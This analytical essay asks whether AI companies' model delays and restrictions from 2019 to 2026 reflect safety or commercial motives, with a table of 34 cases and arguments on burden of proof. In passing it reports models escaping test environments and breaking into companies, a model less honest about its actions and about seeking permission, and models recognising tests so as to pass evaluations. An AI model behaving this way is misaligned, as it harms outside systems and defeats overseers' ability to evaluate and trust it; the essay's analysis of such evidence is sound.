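A company can also change a commitment before it comes due. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining level four of its safety standards by the time it reached level three. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level-three protections, after evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped the original commitment. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had published past versions with the major changes described.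 It later added that the current policy did define the abilities that would trigger level four, though Obsolete pointed out that it lacked the detailed warning signs Anthropic had promised. An outsider should therefore check a delay against both the policy in force when the company planned the model and the one in force when it explains the delay.

The cost of a delay depends on what the company could otherwise have sold. A company that postpones the best model on the market may lose customers to a rival, but it may avoid some embarrassment by postponing a poor one. Safety and commercial motives can also overlap, because an AI agent that ignores instructions is both dangerous and a bad product.

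### GPT-4 and OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. It said it spent the intervening months on safety research and testing, in which more than 50 outside experts tried to make the model misbehave. It published examples of what they found and how it changed the model in response, so this delay is better documented than most.

OpenAI had announced no earlier release date for GPT-4, so it's hard to say that it delayed the model at all. The months of work that included safety testing also made the model more accurate and easier to sell. OpenAI was also short of computing power, and it limited how many messages paying users could send to GPT-4 at launch. Microsoft had put a version of the model into its Bing search engine five weeks before the launch. Forecasters hired by OpenAI had predicted that waiting another six months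 would slow the race among developers somewhat, but OpenAI did not wait. OpenAI did test the model for safety, but a company with no interest in safety would also have needed some of that time.

The case for a safety motive is stronger for the open-weight model that OpenAI planned to release in the summer of 2025. OpenAI postponed it twice. Altman attributed the first delay, in June, to an unexpected research advance. In July, about a week before the new date, he said the company needed more time to run safety tests and review high-risk areas, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. Extra caution made sense because nobody can recall a model's weights after publishing them.

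Skeptics suggested instead that OpenAI might have wanted time to improve on Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on the day Altman announced the July delay. An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), classifies the delay as an "AI Hazard," a potential source of harm. The entry doesn't settle whether safety was the real reason, because it relies on news reports that repeat OpenAI's explanation.

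OpenAI published better evidence on August 5, when it released the model. Its researchers had trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still fell short of the High threshold. Outside experts reviewed the method. A company stalling for commercial reasons would have had little need to do this work, though OpenAI may have begun it before July. The delay was probably mainly about safety, and it lasted about three weeks.

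### Meta, Google and xAI

In April 2025 Meta announced Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 series, while still training it. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta never released Behemoth, and in April 2026 it replaced the Llama series with a new one called Muse. Meta did not claim that it held Behemoth back for safety reasons, so this is a fairly clear commercial failure.

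In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had delayed Muse for several months for safety and security work, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In the full post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), he contrasted Meta with companies that call for a joint slowdown, writing, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

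Zuckerberg named no finding, original date or condition for the release, and cited no outside reviewer who had confirmed the delay. He was using the story to argue that companies don't need a joint slowdown because their own incentives make them careful. Meta also had a commercial reason to delay, because Behemoth's failure had made another weak launch especially risky. In August it had disclosed that a Muse model broke into another company during a test by the security company Irregular, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had given the model internet access. Zuckerberg's account may be true, but there is little reason to be confident in it.

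Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro is an example of a commercial delay described by people inside the company. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in May 2026 that the model would arrive in June. In July, Bloomberg reported that it was months behind because it fell short of internal standards, especially in coding. Google had updated the training data in late June, but the results were "disappointing," according to 新智元's *突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱*, which also attributed the delay to bureaucracy and a shortage of computing power. According to IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in August that Google might have shelved the model, and that the company ranked eighth among AI developers on one index of model quality.

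Google could have given safety as the reason for the delay. In September it disclosed that a Gemini model had broken into three companies during testing in May, a month before the planned launch. The reports about coding make it unlikely that the break-ins caused the delay, and Google didn't claim they did, but someone who knew only the dates might have connected the two.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has repeatedly missed dates that Musk announced himself. He had promised Grok 3 by the end of 2024, and it appeared in February 2025. He then promised Grok 3.5 for May, but xAI skipped it and released Grok 4 in July. Musk had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* recalls, so he could plausibly have claimed to be acting on it. He didn't, and ordinary overoptimism about schedules is the likelier explanation.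 In the same month that Grok 3.5 failed to appear, xAI also missed its own deadline for publishing a final safety framework.

### The delay that nobody outside can audit

Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run is harder to judge. The company has explained it in detail, but outsiders can't check the explanation. Tech Trenches asked how anyone outside Anthropic would know the delay had happened. Outsiders didn't see the original November date and won't see the run start. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough.

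The blog pointed out that the delay wasn't news either. Anthropic had disclosed it on October 26 in its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. In the section on risks to investors, the company wrote that it had postponed the run by over a month to better protect its weights from theft. Five weeks later, after Anthropic had completed the largest initial public offering on record, Amodei's essay presented the delay as a safety measure.

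The prospectus makes the delay more credible, although Tech Trenches considered the two versions a sign of spin. As the blog acknowledged, a company can face legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay to investors before it could earn praise for the essay. It is therefore reasonable to believe that Anthropic delayed the start of the run.

The reason for the delay is less certain. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that the company wanted to protect both its model weights and its intellectual property. Better security would keep a dangerous model away from criminals and hostile governments, but it would also protect the asset Anthropic's revenue depends on. Amodei's essay also gave alignment as a reason. Since no incident prompted the delay, outsiders have no specific finding to examine.

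Anthropic has a better answer on the work it is doing. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That last figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many Anthropic fixed because of the delay. But a company that was only waiting for computers would be less likely to take senior engineers off its main product.

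WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic will extend the delay past January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. But Amodei published no standard for satisfactory progress.

The cost is also hard to measure. Amodei called the delays "costly," and Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that such pauses could reduce its revenue and leave it behind competitors. Yet its shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day he published the essay. Tech Trenches noted that index funds had to buy the stock that day because a major index was adding it, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was a reaction to the essay, though investors evidently didn't regard six weeks of delay as a disaster.

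The Tech Trenches blog was more persuasive about Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new frontier models in capabilities research. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. The essay mentions that an evaluator could judge which research counts as exempt. But Tech Trenches found no promise that anyone would check that Anthropic observes the wait, record which jobs used the new model or publish the record.

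Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," and he wants laws requiring audits and evaluators inside companies. He also said that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. These evaluators could answer many of the blog's questions by reading dated training plans, computing reservations and records of which jobs used which model. But Mowshowitz wrote that the companies have not given evaluators the full "employee-like access" they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

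The public evidence so far suggests that the delay was real and had both safety and business reasons, with safety probably the larger one. Outsiders should be less sure of this than they are that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over its behavior, because in that case OpenAI at least identified what the model had done wrong in tests.

### Whether warnings of danger are marketing

Critics also accuse Anthropic more broadly of exaggerating the dangers of AI to sell its products or shape the law. One of the most prominent is David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI. In May 2025 he said Anthropic tended to publish "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern," and suggested that it had an agenda. In October he accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," meaning that it wanted rules that would hold back smaller competitors.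 Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects these remarks and is plainly favorable to him. Sacks accepted that losing control of a superintelligence was a legitimate worry, but disputed how severe and how close the danger was.

Others have said similar things more mildly. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reported that some in Silicon Valley saw Amodei as a safety-minded leader and others as a "doomer" who wants to slow AI and shut out the competition. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reactions to Amodei's September 2026 essay ranged from calling it a marketing ploy before the share sale to saying its proposal didn't go nearly far enough.

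Tech Trenches based much of its case on timing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 10 days after Amodei's first essay on pacing AI, and it sold shares to the public 11 days before his second. The blog admitted it couldn't prove the timing was deliberate, but it considered the pattern clear enough.

Publishing an essay close to a launch or share sale is less clear evidence of a commercial motive than it looks, because fast-growing AI companies launch products or raise money all the time. If a company has 12 such events in a year, spaced evenly, then 252 days (12 × 21) fall within ten days of one. An essay published on a random day would have a 69 percent chance of landing that close to a launch or share sale. We should therefore expect a few such coincidences from an honest company as well as a cynical one.

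The prospectus is a better test of whether Anthropic uses fear to attract investors. It devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX's devoted 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Long lists of risks are normal, however, because they make it harder for disappointed investors to claim they weren't warned. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the whole document and thought it played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That would be surprising if fear attracts investors, since the prospectus is meant to sell them shares.

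The company may still have been inconsistent. In the prospectus, on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic presented slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together, while in the essay Amodei presented a delay Anthropic had chosen alone. Anthropic had reason to reassure investors in October and to impress lawmakers in November. The accusation that it wants to influence regulation is therefore more plausible than the one that it frightens people into buying its products, though a company that believed in the dangers would want to influence regulation too.

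In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, Amodei listed decisions that he thought showed Anthropic's sincerity, including delaying Mythos, filtering biology questions very aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting a California safety law. He said people could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions had cost Anthropic a substantial amount and did not think any of them was a scheme, though he suspected that other considerations had forced several of them.

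Amodei's remark points to a problem with the accusation of marketing. If critics see a launch as greed and a delay as publicity, nothing the company does could count in its favor. Critics who want a fair test should say beforehand which decision would change their minds. A long, unpublicized delay that lost Anthropic a major customer might be a good candidate, although outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it.

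The motive for a warning also doesn't determine whether it is true. Software companies have confirmed flaws that Mythos Preview found in their products. Hugging Face detected the break-in by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI traced it to them. Anthropic may benefit from people's fear of AI hackers, but these events happened to other companies.

### Counting the cases

The table lists 34 documented decisions from 2019 to November 2026 to delay, restrict or cancel a model or its training. "Culture" means the company chose caution although no rule, incident or outside order is known to have required it. The category is therefore partly a leftover one, and a low confidence rating often means another reason may have mattered more. "Commerce" includes weak models, missed schedules and fear for reputation.

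| Developer and model | What happened | Main cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 | Released in four steps, 2019 | Culture | High |
| Google, LaMDA | Kept from the general public, 2021–23 | Commerce | Medium |
| Anthropic, first Claude | Held back until March 2023, then open only to approved users | Culture | Medium |
| OpenAI, DALL-E 2 | Waiting list, April–September 2022 | Culture | Medium |
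| Google, Imagen | Withheld from May 2022 | Culture | Low |
| Stability AI, Stable Diffusion | Weights held for a later step, August 2022 | Culture | Low |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Seven months of testing and improvement, to March 2023 | Culture | Low |
| Meta, Voicebox | Withheld, 2023 | Culture | Medium |
| OpenAI, Voice Engine | Limited to a few partners, 2024 | Culture | Medium |
| Microsoft, VALL-E 2 | Withheld, 2024 | Culture | Low |
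| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Stricter protections at launch, May 2025 | Written rule | High |
| Meta, Behemoth | Postponed in 2025, never released | Commerce | Medium |
| OpenAI, open-weight model | Postponed, July–August 2025 | Culture | Medium |
| xAI, Grok 3 and 3.5 | Late or skipped, 2024–25 | Commerce | Medium |
| Meta, Muse | Delayed "several months," disclosed September 2026 | Culture | Low |
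| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Kept from the public, February–June 2026 | Culture | High |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind | Selected users only, 2026 | Written rule | Low |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Filters on risky requests, from June 2026 | Culture | Medium |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Switched off, June 2026 | Outside order | High |
| Google, Gemini 3.5 Pro | Postponed, then shelved, summer 2026 | Commerce | High |
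| OpenAI, long-horizon model | Internal use restricted, disclosed July 2026 | Culture | Low |
| OpenAI, latest models for deployment | Reinforcement learning paused for two weeks, summer 2026 | Incident | High |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | Held until August 28, 2026 | Incident | Medium |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Development slowed, August 2026 | Written rule | Medium |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Advanced hacking functions restricted, from September 2026 | Written rule | High |
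| Anthropic, several models | Cyber tests and risky training exercises paused, August 2026 | Incident | High |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Weights held for two weeks, August 2026 | Culture | Low |
| OpenAI, most capable models | Training and tool use stopped for 11 days, September 2026 | Incident | High |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release cancelled, September 2026 | Culture | Medium |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Access restricted at first, September 2026 | Culture | Low |
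| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Vetted customers only, from November 2026 | Written rule | Medium |
| Anthropic, next base model | Pretraining delayed, November 2026 to January | Culture | Medium |
| Anthropic, newer frontier models | General release held, from November 2026 | Culture | Medium |
| Anthropic, each new frontier model | 14-day wait before use in capabilities research | Culture | Medium |

Culture accounts for 20 of the 34 rows, written rules for five, incidents for four, commerce for four and an outside order for one. Without the nine low-confidence rows, culture is still the largest category, with 12 of 25, but only two of its rows, GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, are rated high confidence.

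Some of these decisions mattered far more than others. Anthropic gave up much more by holding back Mythos Preview for months than a research group did by not publishing a voice program. One model can also appear twice, as Astra does, if its developer made separate decisions about building and releasing it.

Most rows in the table describe a restriction, a postponement or a short pause. Four models never reached the public in the form their developers had planned: Behemoth, Grok 3.5, Gemini 3.5 Pro and GPT-6.1 Astra. The table lists commercial reasons for all but GPT-6.1 Astra. No row describes a developer permanently abandoning a pretraining run because the resulting model might be dangerous.

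The best available count of releases comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI. It lists 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Ten rows of the table concern language models from the same companies in that period: GPT-2, LaMDA, the first Claude, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4, Behemoth, OpenAI's open-weight model, Muse, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's two specialist models, which share a row. Those ten decisions equal about 2.7 percent of the number of releases, or about 2 percent without LaMDA and Behemoth, which were mainly commercial cases.

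These percentages probably make restraint look rarer than it was among the most capable models, because many of the 375 releases were small models or minor updates. If only a fifth of them were at the frontier, ten decisions would equal 13 percent of frontier releases. Developers still released nearly everything they announced.

Seventeen of the 34 decisions date from June to November 2026, after GovAI's count ends. Developers were also releasing models quickly by then. Google released four Gemini models in seven weeks, according to 投中网's *互相猜忌的硅谷，又一起给 AI「自进化」喊刹车* (2026). That is about one every 12 days, a shorter interval than Anthropic's 14-day wait.

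GovAI's researchers focused mainly on models that reached Europe late or not at all. They found 68 such cases and tentatively attributed 56 to regulation, mostly data protection law. The table leaves these cases out because the models were available elsewhere, and because the laws concerned personal data and had little to do with catastrophic risk. But judging by these cases, laws with penalties seem to have held back far more launches, at least regionally, than companies' fears about their own models.

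### Why the count is probably wrong

Models that a company quietly abandons leave no public trace, so the table can't establish how often companies decide not to build one. Managers may tell a research team that the company isn't ready for the larger run it proposed, or leaders may drop a model before announcing a name or date. These cases could be the best examples of safety culture, because the company would have stopped early and asked for no credit, but they could equally be failed experiments that nobody wanted to discuss.

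Companies also choose what to disclose, and when. Google reported its models' May break-ins in September, after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU. In 2025 it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised to publish for major models, according to Fortune (2025). The table has no row in which an incident led Google to pause anything, but Google may have paused without telling anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic have more rows partly because they disclose more, so using the table to rank companies would credit or fault Google for disclosing less.

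Legal duties can make companies disclose things they would otherwise keep private. In its prospectus, Anthropic described how four models had escaped their test environments and reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. According to NDTV, the company had not previously disclosed these failures in such detail. Companies that don't sell shares to the public don't have to file a prospectus.

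The reasons companies give are also skewed, because developers would rather blame caution than a bad model. This probably inflates the number of delays the table attributes to culture. The Google and Behemoth delays are in the commerce category largely because insiders talked to reporters. If the insiders had kept quiet and the companies had mentioned safety, the table might now list both under culture, with low confidence.

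The final bias is in which cases get counted. Journalists and researchers pay most attention to famous American developers, and Z.ai is the only Chinese company in the table. The increase in 2026 reflects more dangerous models and a run of serious incidents, but also much closer scrutiny. The same two-week training pause in 2023 might have gone unreported, because few people would have thought to ask about it.

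## Who must prove what before a model is stopped

Companies made nearly all the decisions counted above without proof that the model was dangerous or that it was safe. When nobody can prove either, the outcome depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. A company or government can require those who want to proceed to show that a model is safe enough, or require those who want to stop to show that it isn't.

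### The evidence dilemma

The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures taken early, on thin evidence, may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for firm evidence may leave society unprepared, and a sudden jump in what AI can do might leave no time for a remedy.

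Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, restated the dilemma and put more emphasis on how long a bad rule can last, warning that early action can end up "entrenching ineffective interventions." They also reported that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. They took this as a reason to doubt that waiting will make the risks clearer, and the evidence may even get worse as the risks grow.

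Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and their account of the dilemma doesn't establish which mistake is worse.

### Making developers produce the evidence

The most demanding standard came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Its October 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signers included the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

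This proposal puts the burden of proof on developers, so nobody has to show that superintelligence would be dangerous. Regulators already treat medicines this way, requiring a drug company to run trials before it can sell a new drug. Developers should carry the burden because they have the models, the computers and the records, so they can investigate the danger far more easily than their critics can. They also profit if things go well, while everyone shares the loss if things go badly. And if nobody survives a catastrophe, nobody can use it as evidence for a later ban. OpenAI's proposal for common limits is based on a similar idea, since developers would agree not to pass those limits until they met a safety condition.

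A drug trial has an end, but nobody knows what would produce a consensus about superintelligence. If the science-first view is right about how little researchers understand, the ban could last for decades, which its supporters may accept. But the statement gives a company little help with its next model, which may be somewhat more capable than the last but far from a superintelligence.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, ask for much less. They separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. An order to stop a training run would be substantive, while a duty to register the run, assess its risks and report incidents would be process regulation.

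They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing knowledge and a mistake usually leads only to some extra paperwork. They list 15 such measures, including outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and documented procedures for shutting a model down. By their count, Britain and the United States each had only one fully in place in February 2025, a government institute for AI safety.

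Casper and colleagues want developers to produce evidence, but don't ask them to prove that their models are safe. Their case depends on where the existing evidence comes from. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in early 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Researchers also study what they can measure, and many work for the companies concerned or receive money from them. Lawyers commonly advise engineers not to put dangers in writing, because the documents might be used in a lawsuit. A government that waits for this system to produce evidence may therefore wait a long time.

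They also point to history. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent decades asking for more research before anyone acted. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run that campaign, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay." This is a fair warning about motives, but people remember tobacco because the warnings were right. The warning about GPT-2 rested on thin evidence and looked exaggerated within months.

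Requiring disclosure first can also take too long. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* makes this objection to Amodei, who argued in early 2026 that lawmakers should start with transparency and use what they learned to write stricter rules. California passed its transparency law almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, while Amodei thought powerful AI might be only a year or two away. If he was right, the stricter rules would probably arrive after the systems they were meant to govern. Scientists still support disclosure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from frontier developers.

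### Asking for evidence before restricting anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case for the opposing answer in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the world, but over decades, as electricity did, while people and institutions adapt and keep control. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero. Research could settle that question, but until it does, they don't want governments to base policy on the risk.

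Part of their case concerns probability estimates. In their earlier book *AI Snake Oil*, they wrote that "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions" about artificial general intelligence. Insurers can use records of past house fires to set premiums, but someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent has no such record, so a policy that depends on that figure depends on that person's intuition.

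Narayanan and Kapoor also think restriction is dangerous. If governments respond to a speculative risk by limiting powerful AI to a few companies, they concentrate power, and a failure at one of those companies could do more damage. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient to shocks from any source, for example by improving cyber defenses and monitoring how people use AI. They expect businesses to require a system to perform reliably on less important tasks before trusting it with important decisions. A system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at those tasks and never be given the important decisions.

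Others have made similar arguments with less theory. Casper and colleagues quote two of them. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science." The investor Martin Casado wanted no new rules until researchers understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

The events of 2026 both support and weaken this position. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, so ordinary security worked, as advocates of resilience would hope. But OpenAI's agents did the damage before any customer could ask for a record of good performance. Gradual adoption by businesses protects the public much less from a model that can do harm during development.

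Narayanan and Kapoor, like Casper and colleagues, treat gathering evidence as a goal of policy, so both groups could support many of the same reporting rules. They disagree about what to do with a model that might be dangerous while that evidence is being gathered.

### If-then commitments

Karnofsky's if-then commitments are an attempt to get both camps to agree to the same rules. In his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model gains a specified dangerous ability, and to delay deployment or development if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to ensure that no novice could get that help from it.

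Until a model reaches the threshold, the developer can carry on, as the evidence-first camp wants. After that, the burden of proof is on the developer to show that its safeguards work. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who never expects them can both agree to this, because the skeptic believes the requirement will never take effect.

Thresholds work only for abilities that people can name and test for. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets them only for risks that meet five criteria, one of which is that the risk must be measurable. It lists sandbagging, undermining safeguards and a model copying itself without permission separately, as research categories with no High or Critical level. These are among the behaviors that people worried about misalignment fear most, and under such a framework a model could get better at them without crossing any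 threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework."

### What a delay has to be worth

The disagreement becomes clearer with some arithmetic. Let *C* be the cost of a delay, *L* the loss it might avert, and *p* the chance that it does avert that loss. The delay is worth its cost when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

If the loss is 1,000 times the cost of the delay, the break-even value of *p* is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percent.

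The chance *p* is smaller than the chance that the model is dangerous, because a delay helps only if people use it to fix the problem. If the model has a 1 percent chance of causing the loss, and a delay would prevent it one time in ten, *p* is 0.1 percent.

Suppose we can establish only that *p* lies somewhere between 0.01 percent and 1 percent. Nobody can then show whether *p* is above or below 0.1 percent. The model goes ahead if stopping it requires proof that *p* is above 0.1 percent, and waits if proceeding requires proof that *p* is below 0.1 percent.

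Wrongly skipping the delay is a worse mistake than wrongly taking it, however. If *p* is really 1 percent, the delay is worth 10 times its cost, so skipping it wastes 9 times *C*. If *p* is 0.01 percent, the delay is worth a tenth of its cost, so taking it wastes 0.9 times *C*. If the two values are equally likely, the delay is worth about five times its cost on average. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to wait when the possible loss is large enough. If the loss were only 100 times the cost, the same delay would be worth about half its cost, and the company should go ahead without it.

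Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that every number here is invented, including the ratio of 1,000, and that anyone can justify any restriction by imagining a large enough loss. They would be right. Delay can also cause a disaster. If there is a 0.1 percent chance that waiting leads to an equally large loss, perhaps because a careless rival takes the lead, *p* has to exceed 0.2 percent before the delay is worthwhile. But a company that launches without estimating these numbers has still, in effect, judged that *p* is below its break-even value.

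### Three thousand clean tests

A developer might try to show by testing that the risk is small enough. Suppose that a model fails at some unknown rate *f*, and that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure. The chance of that happening is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a clean record is approximately

*f* = 3 / *n*.

For 100 clean tests, this gives the 3 percent limit mentioned earlier. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent at the same 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 clean tests.

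A failure rate of 0.1 percent per task can still be too high, because a popular model performs millions of tasks. If any failure could cause the full loss, keeping the total chance below 0.1 percent over a million tasks would require a failure rate below one in a billion, and about 3 billion clean tests to demonstrate it. Most failures are minor, so the actual requirement is much less strict. But a developer that has to prove safety by testing alone may need more tests than it can run, while its critics may need only one failure to show that the model is unsafe.

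The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If 3,000 tests consist of 30 situations repeated 100 times each, the developer has sampled only 30 situations, and the upper limit on the failure rate in a new situation is about 10 percent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared when staff used a long-running model and that existing tests had not captured. Passing more of the same tests would not have ruled out these failures. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures before restoring limited use.

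### Models that recognize a test

A model that behaves well because it knows it is being tested can pass any number of tests. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured it by giving models records of conversations and tasks and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with about 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing.

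Models also remark, without being prompted, that they might be in a test. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model did this in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated alignment audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signals connected with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. A few months later, Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to give a formal assessment. It had found no flagrant misbehavior, but the model talked about being tested so often that Apollo didn't think the results were good evidence for or against the model's alignment.

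Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 13 percent of 3,000 tests, 2,610 informative ones remain, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to about 0.115 percent. If it recognizes 90 percent, only 300 remain and the limit rises to 1 percent. The tester may not know how many tests the model recognized, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

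The 13 percent figure may also understate the damage, because the tests a model recognizes are probably not a random sample. A staged chance to blackmail an executive or steal its own weights looks much more artificial than a request to fix some code, so the model may recognize exactly the tests that concern the largest losses.

### The eve of the Challenger launch

Engineers have faced a reversed burden of proof before. On the evening of January 27, 1986, NASA officials held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. The next morning was forecast to be cold, and Thiokol's engineers worried that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints. They recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest previous flight.

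NASA's managers objected strongly, and one said he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Its engineers repeated their warnings, but a senior executive, Jerald Mason, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation without the engineers. Challenger launched the next morning at 36 degrees and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing its crew of seven.

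Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission investigating the accident that his side had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. He called this the total reverse of a normal flight review, where a contractor had to show that its hardware was ready. Lund similarly testified that they had tried to prove to NASA that the motor wouldn't work, and couldn't.

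The data the engineers presented that night were ambiguous. The worst leak of hot gas past a seal had come on the coldest flight, but another had come on a warm one. The commission later looked at every flight, including those without damage, and found that all four launches at 63 degrees or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. The company already had this evidence, but nobody had set it out that way in the hours available.

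The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Casper and colleagues cite Challenger's own nine successful flights as an example of how a good record makes engineers complacent. By the rule above, 24 flights without a loss are compatible with a failure rate of about 12 percent. None of those flights had launched in such cold weather, so they were even weaker evidence about whether it was safe to launch that morning.

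The comparison with AI is useful mainly because it shows how the way a question is put to engineers under pressure can decide the answer. The cases differ in other ways. Thiokol's engineers could name the part that might fail and explain why, and a warmer day would have removed the danger. An AI researcher with a general worry about misalignment often can't name a part that might fail or say how long to wait. Spaceflight also had an established rule about who had to prove what, so people could see that the meeting had reversed it, while AI developers have no such custom. And NASA and Thiokol were separate organizations, whereas an AI company is both the contractor that vouches for the product and the customer that wants to launch it.

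GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to the Challenger case than most, because OpenAI had a specific finding. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor at being honest about its actions and asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release, and with that finding it hardly needed a rule about the burden of proof to do so.

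### "Cannot rule out"

Developers now often act on findings that fall short of proof. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its level-three protections without having concluded that the model needed them. In a small trial, participants had written plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with access to Opus 4 scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those with only the internet. Anthropic said that it had clearly ruled out the danger for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, and it called the protections precautionary.

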